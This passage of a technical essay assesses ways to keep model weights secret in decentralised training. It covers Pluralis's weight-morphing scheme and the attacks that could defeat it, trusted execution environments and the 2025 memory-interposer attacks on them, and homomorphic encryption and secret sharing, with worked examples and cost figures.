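The earlier stage now sends (−2, 3) after the first step and (−2, −3) after the second, and the later stage still produces (6, 5) each time. An attacker who combines copies from different times gets something else:

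| Earlier stage copied at | Later stage from time 0 | Later stage from time 1 | Later stage from time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | **(6, 5)** | (4, −1) | (−4, −5) |
| Time 1 | (−4, 1) | **(6, 5)** | (−6, −1) |
| Time 2 | (−4, −5) | (−6, −1) | **(6, 5)** |

To join the earlier stage from time 0 to the later stage from time 2, the attacker needs the product of the transforms in between, which the researchers call the *bridge matrix*:

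$$B = T(1)\,T(2) = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix turns the old message (3, 2) into the new one, (−2, −3). For a model of width 2,048, it has about 4.2 million entries. A node that was present at time 2 received *T*(2) but not *T*(1). It could still bridge a gap of one step, so the researchers make newcomers wait two steps.

Some boundaries have a weight matrix on only one side. The nodes can insert an identity matrix (which changes nothing) on the other side and morph that. They can't do this on both sides, because an attacker could delete both inserted matrices.

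### Skip connections, normalisation and rounding

A transformer layer adds its output to its input. The input skips past the layer's weights, so after a morphing step it would arrive in the old coordinates while the output arrived in the new ones. The researchers therefore multiply the skipped values by an extra matrix *Q*, which they update at every step:

$$Q(t) = T_{\text{in}}(t)^{-1}\,Q(t-1)\,T_{\text{out}}(t)$$

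Here *T*_in and *T*_out are the transforms at the layer's input and output. *Q* depends on both, so an attacker can't simply combine the input side of a stage from one day with the output side from another. The researchers call such stages *fully incompatible* across time. Without skip connections, stages are only *partly incompatible*, because each half depends on only one boundary.

Normalisation is a problem because it isn't a matrix multiplication. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its numbers. RMSNorm works with *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. In the example, (3, 2), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3) all have a squared length of 13, so RMSNorm divides them by the same number. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on the same property. The older LayerNorm first subtracts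 the mean, which is 2.5 for (3, 2) but 0.5 for (−2, 3), so rotating before LayerNorm gives a different result from rotating after it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to avoid this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights and using RMSNorm instead.

Orthogonal matrices also limit rounding errors. A matrix's *condition number* is the most it stretches any vector divided by the least, and for an orthogonal matrix it is 1. In the researchers' analysis, the largest possible error grows in proportion to the number of transforms if they are orthogonal, and exponentially if they are not. With a condition number of 1.02, the exponential factor reaches about 400 million after 1,000 transforms. The researchers draw their orthogonal matrices uniformly at random, so an attacker has no reason to guess one over another.

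They applied 10,000 such transforms to two small public models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity on Wikipedia text changed by less than 0.01. With 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory, errors built up until the models became unusable. They solved this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk, applying every transform to that copy, and loading a rounded version into the GPU each time. Perplexity then stayed stable in every format.

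### Training with Muon but not Adam

During training, the gradient changes coordinates along with the weights. If *W* becomes *WT*, its gradient *G* becomes *G*(*T*⁻¹)ᵀ, which equals *GT* when *T* is orthogonal. The optimiser's running averages are still in the old coordinates, so the node has to convert them too. It can convert an average of past gradients by multiplying it by the same matrix as the gradient.

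Adam and AdamW also keep an average of squared gradients, which a node can't convert because squaring removes the signs. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squares of (1, 1), but after a 45-degree rotation their squares are (2, 0) and (0, 2). A node that stored only (1, 1) can't tell which is right. Covenant-72B used AdamW, so it would have needed a different optimiser.

The researchers used Muon, which keeps only the average gradient *M*. Muon splits *M* into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, then drops the stretch:

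$$M = A S C^{\top} \;\rightarrow\; A C^{\top}$$

Since *MT* = *AS*(*C*ᵀ*T*), Muon turns the rotated gradient into *AC*ᵀ*T*, which is the original update in the new coordinates. Training therefore takes the same path as it would without the transforms. Transforms that aren't orthogonal change the path. To correct for this, a node would have to store the product of all past transforms, and anyone who had that product could undo the scrambling.

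To test this, the researchers trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens of web text and morphed the weights every 500,000 tokens, or about 3,800 times. The number ε measures how far a transform departs from an orthogonal one. These were the final losses:

| Transforms | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Orthogonal | 3.27 | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| ε = 0.01 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
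| ε = 0.1 | 3.66 | 3.74 | 4.48 |
| ε = 0.5 | 5.09 | 5.01 | 5.13 |

Orthogonal transforms did no measurable harm, while ε = 0.5 eventually made training unstable.

### Costs on real networks

One transform every 100 training steps added 1.6% to the training time and less than 1% to memory use. For inference on Llama 3.2 1B with a transform every 30 seconds, the researchers estimated about 3% more delay, 0.1% more data to send and 10% more GPU memory, mostly for the extra matrices at the skip connections and normalisation steps. A morphing step took 0.05 seconds, which is under 0.2% of 30 seconds, so they presumably reached 3% by counting the step once for each of the model's 16 layers.

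These results all come from simulations on a single machine, and the method would be harder to use with larger models on home connections. Each transform is a square matrix with as many rows as the model's width. At four bytes per number, it takes up 17 megabytes for Llama 3.2 1B but 268 megabytes for a model as wide as Covenant-72B, which would take about 21 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. The nodes could instead exchange a short random seed and each generate the matrix from it. But generating the matrix takes most of the time in a morphing step, and the work grows with the cube of the width, so a model as wide as Covenant-72B would need 64 times as much work as Llama 3.2 1B.

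Pluralis doesn't appear to have used the method in its latest public run. The model card for Pluralis-8B in *Agora* lists the techniques for compressing activations and averaging replicas, but not scrambling. Scrambling also wouldn't have kept that model from Pluralis, because the company's own nodes held every stage at the same time.

### Retraining a mismatched set

An attacker with a complete but mismatched set of stages could try to repair it by training. To measure how much training this would take, the researchers treated every layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate stage and scrambled the weights so that no layer fitted the next. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. They then trained it on FineWeb, a large collection of web text.

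Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to get there from scratch, and reaching 17 took roughly 80%. The researchers got similar results with Meta's published weights and with a version they trained themselves. These figures correspond to excludability ratios of 0.6 to 0.8, far above the 0.1 that the researchers consider high enough to be safe.

These ratios may be too high for a real system, because the test made the attacker's job unusually hard. With 16 layers as separate stages, the attacker had to repair 15 boundaries. Pluralis-8B had 32 layers but only seven stages, so an attacker would face six mismatches, with four to six intact layers between them. The researchers mention that a model with only a few mismatches trained best at a learning rate close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, while one with many needed a rate close to that of training from scratch.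 A few mismatches would therefore probably take much less training to repair, but the paper gives results only for models with many mismatches.

The attacker could also use a better method. The researchers fine-tuned the stitched weights, although only one bridge matrix was missing at each boundary. An attacker could freeze the stolen stages and train just those matrices. For Pluralis-8B, this would mean training six matrices of about 26 million numbers each, less than 2% of the model. The paper reports no such test, so 60% is what one attack required and not a proven minimum.

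Perplexity on one collection of web text is also a narrow measure. Meta's original model scored about 19, worse than the 17 that a model trained from scratch reached after 20 billion tokens, even though Meta had trained on much more varied data. An attacker who wanted the original model's full range of abilities might find retraining harder than these figures suggest.

### The odds of holding a matching set

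The attacker needs no retraining if it collects stages that already fit. Suppose, as before, that the model has *S* stages with *R* replicas each, and that the attacker controls a share *p* of the nodes. Let *N* be the number of morphing steps. Since a node can bridge a gap of one step, stages from three consecutive steps can all be converted to the middle one. With fully incompatible stages, the attacker therefore has to hold every stage within the same three steps. The chance of this is approximately

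$$(N-2)\,(3pR)^S$$

With partly incompatible stages, it is enough to hold each pair of neighbours within some three steps, and different pairs can come from different times. If *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(3*R*) is the chance of holding a given stage within three steps, the chance of success is

$$\left[1-(1-q^2)^{N-2}\right]^{S-1} \approx \left[(N-2)(3pR)^2\right]^{S-1}$$

The approximation works only when the result is small. For an attacker with 0.1% of the nodes, ten replicas, 32 stages and 10,000 steps (three and a half days at one every 30 seconds), the full formulas give:

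| Stages | What the attacker has to hold | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Not scrambled | Every stage at some time | Almost 100% |
| Partly incompatible | Every pair of neighbours within some three steps | 99.5% |
| Fully incompatible | All 32 stages within the same three steps | About 1 in 10⁴⁵ |

The bottom row is the main security claim for transformers, and it depends heavily on the attacker controlling only a small share of the nodes. The researchers assume that most participants are honest, but an honest majority is far from enough, because by their own formula an attacker with 5% of the nodes would have a 99% chance of success.

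The calculation also assumes that attackers get stages only by running them. If newcomers can download checkpoints of several stages saved at the same moment, those stages fit together and the scrambling gives no protection.

### Working out the transforms from the weights

The 1 in 10⁴⁵ also assumes that an attacker can't work out a bridge matrix across more than one step. This is doubtful, for reasons that the paper doesn't consider and that nobody appears to have tested. If a finished model is serving customers, its weights change only through the transforms. Someone who has held the same stage at times *t* and *t′* has both versions of its output weights, and

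$$V(t') = V(t)\,B$$

where *B* is the bridge matrix between the two times. In a transformer, the matrix *V* at the end of a layer usually has several times as many rows as columns, so this equation normally has exactly one solution, which ordinary least squares can find. In the two-number example, *V*(0)⁻¹*V*(2) gives the same *B* as before. The stage's input weights reveal the bridge at its other boundary in the same way.

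Suppose an attacker holds stages 1 and 2 together on Monday, and stages 2 and 3 together on Thursday. By comparing the two copies of stage 2, the attacker can work out how its boundaries changed and convert Monday's stage 1 to fit Thursday's stages 2 and 3. The skip connections don't prevent this, because the attacker can correct *Q* with the same bridge matrices. The attacker can repeat this along the whole model if they have held each pair of neighbouring stages together at some time. This is the same condition as for partly incompatible stages, so the chance of success in the example rises from 1 in 10⁴⁵ to 99.5%.

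A related attack has already worked on models that run on customers' own devices, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. In the systems they studied, a protected processor scrambles the weights and passes them to an ordinary GPU, in some cases scrambling them afresh every few rounds. The researchers lined up four scrambled versions of the same weights, separated what had changed from what had not, and obtained close copies of models that several published schemes were meant to protect.

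Their attack doesn't directly apply to a pipeline. It relied on a public model similar to the secret one, and the schemes only reordered and rescaled columns or added simple masks, because the protected processor had to undo the scrambling with little computation. A pipeline can use full rotations, since the next stage's weights absorb the inverse. But both cases show that repeatedly scrambling fixed weights can give an attacker more information.

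Learning also changes the weights during training, so *V*(*t*)*B* only approximates *V*(*t′*), and the estimate gets worse the longer the attacker waits. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, saw this in tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They rotated fine-tuned weights and tried to recover the rotation by comparing them with the public originals. Recovery got worse as fine-tuning moved the weights further from the originals, until it was little better than guessing. However, they used a deliberately high learning rate, and their weights had unknown rotations on both sides, which makes the problem harder. An attacker might do better late in a long run, when weights change slowly.

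### Staying in one stage

Changing the weights doesn't protect against an attacker who stays in the same stage. The method requires nodes to delete each transform, but nobody can check that they do. Even an owner who never received the transform could compute it by comparing the weights just before and just after the step. Anyone who stays in a stage therefore knows every change at both of its boundaries, even during training. The published odds don't cover this case because they are based on a new random assignment at every step.

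Two nodes could then collect the whole model by taking turns:

1. One node rejoins until it gets stage 1 and stays there.
2. The other rejoins until it gets stage 2. The attacker now has two stages that fit.
3. The node in stage 1 leaves and rejoins until it gets stage 3. Meanwhile, the node in stage 2 records the changes at its boundaries.
4. They continue in this way to the last stage.

If the organiser assigns stages at random, collecting each new stage takes 32 attempts on average, so collecting the whole model takes about 1,000, compared with about 130 without scrambling.

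The waiting time for newcomers matters more. The researchers suggest a one-minute wait with a transform every 30 seconds. Making 1,000 attempts would take about 17 hours at one a minute and almost three years at one a day. Stages collected during training might also need some repair, as they would without scrambling.

### Working out the transforms from activations

*Unextractable Protocol Models* does examine another way to find a bridge matrix. If the same text passes through the model at two different times and the underlying weights haven't changed, the activations *X* at a boundary differ only by the transforms:

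$$X(t') = X(t)\,B$$

An attacker who saw both sets of activations could solve for *B*, and the excludability ratio would fall almost to zero. The researchers consider this impractical because the system sends random texts from a very large collection through different pipelines, so the same text is unlikely to reach the attacker twice.

They acknowledge that an attacker that also controlled an earlier stage at both times could force a match by ignoring the real text and sending the same made-up values, converted to the current coordinates. As a defence, they propose comparing each node's activations with those from earlier steps and from other replicas of the same stage, and expelling nodes whose output looks unusual. *SENTINEL* (2026) develops checks on the activations and gradients that pass between pipeline stages, mainly to stop participants from sabotaging the training.

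The paper doesn't test this defence. Because the coordinates keep changing, a check that compares activations with earlier ones could use only properties that rotation preserves, such as length. An attacker could also replay real activations it recorded earlier. These would look normal as a group even though they belonged to the wrong text, and catching them would probably require another node to repeat the calculation.

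Once the model is open to customers, an attacker may not need to falsify anything, because it can become a customer and submit the same long text while its node holds one stage, then again when the node holds the next. With ten replicas, the text would pass through the attacker's node about once in ten attempts. The node could recognise the text because rotation preserves the lengths of the vectors and the distances between them, as Yukhimchuk and colleagues point out.

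In *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (2006), Liu, Giannella and Kargupta showed that an attacker can reverse a secret rotation exactly if they know as many independent vectors as there are dimensions. For a model with a width of 2,048, a text of slightly more than 2,048 tokens might be enough. The attacker could then join stages from any two times and would have the same chance of obtaining the model as without scrambling. The operator could insert random words before each customer's text to change the activations, but this might also change the answers.

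Liu and colleagues also described an attack that requires no matching texts, only samples of the same kind of data. It finds the directions in which the original and the rotated data vary most and matches them in order, strongest first. Each direction could still point either way, so the attack tries every combination of signs and keeps the one that makes the two sets most alike.

The attack worked well on census records with three attributes. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and each one doubles the number of sign combinations, so the attack as described would take far too long. It also fails when the data varies about equally in several directions. A modern version might determine the signs one at a time, or recover only the strongest directions and leave the rest to fine-tuning, but nobody appears to have tried this on a scrambled pipeline.

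### Does scrambling hide the training text?

The method aims to protect the weights, but rotating the activations might also make it harder for a node to read the text that passes through it. To hide text from a cloud provider, Yukhimchuk and colleagues have the customer rotate the text's vectors before sending them, and the provider runs a correspondingly rotated model. Without the rotation, an attacker's ten best guesses for each token included the right one more than 35% of the time. With it, the figure was at most 1.3% for their strongest attack.

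Rotation alone didn't hide the tokens. Each token's vector has a characteristic length, which rotation doesn't change. When the customer used the public token vectors, an attacker could identify almost every token from just the length of its vector. The customer had to fine-tune the vectors and keep the new ones secret.

In a pipeline, the node that runs the first stage receives the text in readable form, so scrambling doesn't hide the text from it. Scrambling could hinder a middle node that tries to read activations with the help of a public model, as in the attack by Dai and colleagues, but Pluralis hasn't tested this.

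### Copying the model through its outputs

Scrambling doesn't change the model's answers, so it can't stop an attacker from sending the model many questions and training another model to imitate its answers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* mentions several such attacks but leaves them out of its analysis, which covers only attackers who take part in the system.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that queries to a commercial model can reveal its final projection layer, which turns internal vectors into scores for each possible next token. It also proved that outputs alone can't reveal which coordinates the model uses for those vectors, because rotating the vectors and adjusting the weights to match leaves every output the same. An attacker doesn't need the original coordinates, though, since any consistent set gives an equally good model.

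Participants may be able to imitate the model more easily than ordinary customers can. A node in the last stage calculates a probability for every possible next token, for every text that passes through it, including texts that other people have paid to process. Chatbots usually show customers only the chosen words. The probabilities contain much more information for training an imitation, and the node's owner can record them without breaking any rule the other nodes could check. Nobody has measured how much computing an imitator would save by training on them, so the excludability ratio of a scrambled model could be well below 0.6 even if no participant ever reassembled the stages.

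## Can a node train on weights it cannot read?

A node that trains a substitute or a scrambled stage still works with numbers its owner can read. Two other approaches aim to let nodes train the whole real model while their owners see only meaningless data. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) decrypts the weights in a protected part of the machine that even the machine's administrator can't read. Cryptographic methods never assemble readable weights on any machine.

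TEEs now slow training only slightly, but researchers have broken them using physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. A participant who owns the machine has that access. The cryptographic methods don't have this weakness, but they are far too slow to train a language model.

### How a TEE receives the weights

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main TEEs for servers. Both protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. Intel's older SGX protects individual programs. An organiser could use a TEE to keep a model like Covenant-72B secret as follows:

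1. The organiser publishes the training program and its *measurement*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. A participant starts the program in a TEE. The processor computes the measurement as the program loads and encrypts the program's memory with a key that the operating system never gets.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. This step is *remote attestation*.
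4. The organiser's server checks the signature and the measurement. If both are correct, it sends the key to the weights over a connection that ends inside the TEE.
5. The TEE decrypts the weights and trains them. It encrypts everything that it sends to memory, disk or other chips.
6. At the end of the round, the TEE encrypts its pseudo-gradient with a key that only attested nodes have. The participant's machine passes the encrypted file on without being able to read it.

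Without the measurement, the encryption would not protect the weights, because a participant could add a line to the program that saves the decrypted weights to an ordinary file. The organiser also has to check the program for mistakes, since attestation only shows that a node is running the approved version.

If the TEE works, it provides both weight confidentiality and data privacy during training. Participants can't study one another's updates, because only TEEs decrypt them. A validator inside a TEE could still test each update separately, which would be impossible with secure aggregation. Cheating also becomes harder, although a participant could still feed bad data to an unaltered program. The finished model has to stay inside TEEs too if its weights are to remain confidential, and its answers may reveal text it memorised.

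### Extending the protection to GPUs

TEEs used to cover only a computer's CPU, but nearly all training computation happens on GPUs. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang et al., 2025) describes NVIDIA's H100 as the first commercially available GPU with a TEE. NVIDIA's newer B200 and RTX Pro 6000 also have one. Covenant-72B required B200s, so its nodes already had suitable GPUs. The paper's list of GPUs with TEEs does not include the consumer cards that trained Pluralis's Node0.

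The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own attestation report. It then encrypts its traffic with the main processor and with other GPUs. The weights are readable only inside the chip packages. A GPU's memory is in the same package as its processor, so it is hard to attach a probe to it. The main processor's memory is on separate modules that anyone can unplug, and the attacks of 2025 targeted the connection to these modules.

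### The cost of protected training

A TEE barely slows the calculations inside a GPU. Most of the slowdown in training comes from encrypting the data that GPUs send one another.

Lee and colleagues measured how much encryption slows ordinary data-parallel training on several GPUs in one machine. NVIDIA hadn't yet released the drivers for protecting a group of GPUs, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own software. With four GPUs, it made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters.

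The GPUs normally send gradients in many small pieces while they are still computing, so the transfers cost almost no time. With a TEE, the GPUs have to encrypt and check every piece. For *n* GPUs and *k* exchanges per training step, Lee and colleagues count

$$4k(n-1)$$

cryptographic operations. GPT2-XL needed 142 exchanges, which makes 1,704 operations with four GPUs. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown from 41.6-fold to about threefold. Each GPU also processed only one text at a time, so there was little computing over which to spread the cost.

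Tests on newer hardware gave much better results. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on eight B200s in one machine, with and without protection. NVIDIA's own encryption slowed the links between GPUs by only about 10% to 18%.

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
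| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low figures, but they compared the two modes on the same machine with the same software. They measured only speed and assumed that the security works.

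They didn't test training across several machines, where the overhead could be larger. In confidential mode, a GPU can't exchange data directly with the network card, so data must pass through the main processor and a slower encrypted channel. This would be a serious problem for a run that synchronises after every step, but it hardly matters for one like Covenant-72B. Each of its nodes received about 39 gigabytes of updates per round, by the earlier estimate. Moving this to a GPU would take 4 to 11 seconds of a 21-minute round at the 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured on the encrypted channel.

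Nodes that only generate text for reinforcement learning could also use TEEs. Asad and Grunseid found that generation in a TEE was about 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% slower with standard software. The standard software made the GPU wait while each new token went through the encrypted channel.

### From phones to whole language models

Early TEEs had too little memory for a whole model. Mo, Haddadi and colleagues (2021) tested *PPFL*, their federated learning system for mobile devices, on a board whose TEE had 16 mebibytes of memory. About 8 million weights at two bytes each would fill that memory, leaving no room for the other numbers that training needs.

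PPFL solves this by training one layer at a time. Each device trains the first layer inside its TEE, with a temporary classifier on top so that it can compute a loss. It sends the encrypted layer to a server, where another TEE averages the layers from all the devices. This repeats until the layer stops improving. The devices then move the finished layer into ordinary memory, freeze it, and start on the next one.

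The researchers tested PPFL on small image classifiers. Gradient inversion produced only noise, because the attacker never saw a gradient. The precision of membership inference fell from 87.4% to 50.6% on one classifier, where guessing would give 50%. Protection increased processor time by up to about 15%, memory use by up to about 18% and energy use by up to about 21%. Training every layer took at least three times as long as ordinary federated learning, although training only the first few layers was often enough to reach similar accuracy.

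PPFL protects the data but not the model, since every device ends up with the finished layers in readable form. The devices can keep the last layer inside their TEEs, which is how PPFL stopped membership inference. But a participant who wanted the model could train a new last layer on top of the others, which would probably take little compute.

*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) points out that PPFL is inherently slow because it trains layers one after another. It also describes Citadel, which runs training and averaging in separate SGX enclaves. Today's protected virtual machines can hold a whole model, and *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) studies federated learning inside them.

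NEAR AI, a company that develops AI on blockchains, proposes using TEEs for decentralised training. Participants would pool money to train a model, publish its encrypted weights, and share the income. Only TEEs could decrypt the weights, and only for paying customers. The company argues that homomorphic encryption is too slow for this and calls attacks on TEEs that exploit indirect clues "an addressable problem". It is developing the system with Phala Network, whose software was among the targets researchers broke in 2025.

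### When the attacker owns the machine

Server TEEs are meant for data centres. A customer who rents a machine there wants protection from the operator's software and other customers, and relies on the operator to keep intruders out of the building. In a decentralised run, the potential attacker may keep the machine at home and can open it at any time.

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. Intel (2025) describes Battering RAM and WireTap, which worked on servers with DDR4 memory. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* gives their costs. TEE.fail, by the team behind WireTap, also works with the newer DDR5.

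| Attack | What the interposer does | What the researchers reached | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Redirects memory addresses | Data protected by SGX, which they could read and change | Under $50 |
| WireTap | Records encrypted data | SGX attestation keys | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Records encrypted data | Intel attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys inside AMD's SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

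WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way the processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times. Suppose an attacker knows that a program stores a 0 or a 1 at some address, and that a 0 appears on the connection as 7F and a 1 as C2. The sequence 7F, C2, C2, 7F then means 0110. Reading billions of varied weights like this would be impractical, but a cryptographic key is short, and the processor handles it in small, predictable pieces.

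This weakness is a side effect of making TEEs large enough for modern programs. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that an earlier version of SGX avoided such repetition but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel switched to the simpler encryption to support a terabyte.

A stolen attestation key is more useful to an attacker than the contents of one machine's memory. The attacker can use it to sign a false report that an unprotected computer is running the approved program in a TEE. In a training run, the organiser's server would accept the report and send the key that decrypts the weights. Chuang and colleagues forged such reports with a key from a fully updated Intel machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran GPU programs without any protection.

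Their targets included Phala's dstack, which developers use to run software in TEEs, and Secret Network, a blockchain on which every validating machine keeps the same master key in its TEE. The researchers obtained the key for the whole network by breaking into one TEE. A training run that gives every TEE the same key to the weights would have the same weakness.

TEE.fail requires physical access and control of the operating system, and a machine's owner has both. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Their equipment costs less than a thousandth of the estimated $1.6 million cost of Covenant-72B. Since the attack requires almost no computing beyond what a node already does to take part, the excludability ratio is again close to zero.

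TEEs still make a leak less likely, because a thief has to tamper with hardware, which takes some skill. But with dozens of participants, even a small chance of a leak from each one adds up, and a valuable model would attract people who join to steal it.

### What the manufacturers advise

Intel and AMD say they never promised protection against this kind of attack. Intel did not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, citing limits it had published in 2021. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) repeated that such attacks were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix.

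In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, but it does not help an organiser whose participants own their machines. Chuang and colleagues note that many blockchain projects accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is.

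Intel (2026) describes a mode in some newer Intel processors that stores a short check value with each small block of memory to detect whether someone has altered the block. This helps against Battering RAM, which redirects memory, but not against WireTap and TEE.fail, which only need to read it. The check values also take space from error correction, which makes the memory less reliable. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory, so a full fix would require new chips.

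For now, the main defence is to control where the machines are. The Hacker News (2025) relays advice to use physically secure sites and cloud providers with independent physical security. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or lists of individual processors known to be in secure buildings. An attestation key stolen from a processor that is not on such a list is useless.

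An organiser could therefore require participants to rent their nodes from approved data centres, where they would have no physical access to the machines. Many participants in a run like Covenant-72B might accept this, since servers with eight B200s are usually in data centres already. The organiser would have to trust a few cloud companies instead of every participant. But people with their own hardware couldn't take part, and neither could a hospital that isn't allowed to move its records to an outside data centre.

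### Calculating with encrypted numbers

*Homomorphic encryption* preserves some of the arithmetic relations between numbers that ordinary encryption destroys. A node can therefore calculate with the encrypted numbers, and whoever has the secret key can decrypt the result.

Leng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Coordinate Descent for Privacy-Preserving Multiparty Linear Regression*, describe a simple version, Paillier encryption. It starts from two secret prime numbers, which have hundreds of digits in practice but can be 3 and 5 in an example. Their product is *N* = 15, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by *N*² = 225. With 16 as the other public number, the encryption of a number *m* is

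$$E(m) = 16^m \times r^{15} \bmod 225$$

where *r* is a random number that makes repeated encryptions of the same *m* look different.

Suppose a layer has the secret weights 3 and 4. The owner encrypts 3 with *r* = 2, which gives 53, and 4 with *r* = 7, which gives 223. A node with the inputs 2 and 1 needs to compute 3 × 2 + 4 × 1. In Paillier encryption, raising an encrypted number to a power multiplies the hidden number, and multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the hidden ones. The node therefore computes

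$$53^2 \times 223^1 \bmod 225 = 7$$

and sends back 7. The owner's secret key consists of two numbers, which in this example are both 4. The owner raises 7 to the fourth power, which leaves a remainder of 151, and then computes (151 − 1) / 15 = 10. Multiplying by 4 gives 40, and the remainder after division by 15 is 10, the correct answer. The node has used the weights without learning them.

With Paillier encryption, a node can add two encrypted numbers, but it can multiply an encrypted number only by one it knows. This is enough for the first layer, where the node knows the inputs. But the first layer's output is encrypted, so the second layer has to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted inputs, which Paillier does not support.

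Newer schemes such as CKKS can both add and multiply encrypted numbers, but each multiplication uses up part of a limited allowance. Once the allowance runs out, the numbers must be refreshed through a slow process called *bootstrapping*. These schemes also can't directly compute functions that need operations other than addition and multiplication, so designers approximate them.

Someone must also hold the secret key. If every participant had it, any of them could decrypt the weights. If only the organiser had it, participants would have to trust the organiser with the model and perhaps with their updates.

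### POSEIDON

Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2020), in *POSEIDON*, avoid this problem by dividing the key. Their system lets a group such as a consortium of hospitals train a network that none of them can read:

1. The participants jointly create a public key for encryption. Each keeps one share of the secret key, and decryption requires all the shares.
2. Every participant receives the encrypted weights and combines them with its own readable data. The result is an encrypted gradient.
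3. The participants add up their encrypted gradients, and one of them uses the sum to update the encrypted weights.
4. When the encrypted numbers need refreshing, all the participants do it together by exchanging messages.

This keeps the weights confidential and the data private during training, even if all but one of the participants collude. Unlike with secure aggregation, the model stays encrypted, even after training. Any participant can run it on an encrypted question, but all of them have to cooperate to convert the answer into a form the customer can decrypt. No participant can therefore use or sell the model without the others.

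POSEIDON is unsuitable for a network where people come and go, because if one participant loses its key share or refuses to cooperate, nobody can decrypt anything. Sav and colleagues also assume that everyone follows the protocol. If Covenant-72B used POSEIDON, its validator couldn't test individual updates because it couldn't read them. The answers to customers' questions could still allow membership inference, which the paper does not analyze.

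The main obstacle for large models is speed. Sav and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with the data divided among ten participants. The network had three layers, with 64 units in each hidden layer, and about 55,000 weights in total. They estimated training times for larger image classifiers with 50 participants from the time a single training step took.

| Task | Participants | Training time | Accuracy with POSEIDON | Accuracy with pooled, unencrypted data |
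|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 88 minutes | 89.9% | 92.1% |
| Objects in 10 classes, smaller network | 50 | 175 hours (estimate) | 51.8% | 54.6% |
| Objects in 10 classes, larger network | 50 | 185 hours (estimate) | 61.1% | 63.6% |
| Objects in 100 classes | 50 | 1,404 hours (estimate) | 41.1% | 43.6% |

(For the three object classifiers, the accuracy figures come from simulations that used POSEIDON's approximations without the encryption.)

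POSEIDON's encrypted training lost little accuracy, and participants gained by cooperating. One training alone on a fiftieth of the data would have reached only 8.2% accuracy on the task with 100 classes. But the digit network is tiny. At six operations per weight per example, training it took about 33 billion arithmetic operations, which a laptop could do in a few seconds without encryption. POSEIDON took 88 minutes on ten servers, more than a thousand times as long. Those servers also had a fast local network, and the frequent messages between participants would take longer over the internet.

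Covenant-72B took about 15 trillion times as many operations as the digit network. At the same speed, POSEIDON would need about 2.4 billion years to train it. This is only a rough comparison, because training time doesn't grow exactly in proportion to the number of operations. Newer hardware and methods should be much faster than POSEIDON, a system from 2020, but they would have to be many millions of times faster to make such a run practical.

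### Splitting numbers between servers

*Secret sharing* hides a number by splitting it into random-looking parts. A weight of 3 could become 11 on server A and −8 on server B. The parts add up to the weight, but neither reveals it alone. Real systems use remainders after division by a large number, so that every possible part is equally likely. *Multiparty computation* is the general name for methods that let several machines compute on data that none of them can read.

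Addition is easy, because each server adds its own parts. Multiplication requires help from random numbers that the servers prepare in advance. Suppose they want to multiply the weight 3 by an input of 2, which is also secret. They have already shared two random numbers, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, and their product, 20:

| Number | Server A's part | Server B's part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 11 | −8 | 3 |
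| Input | 9 | −7 | 2 |
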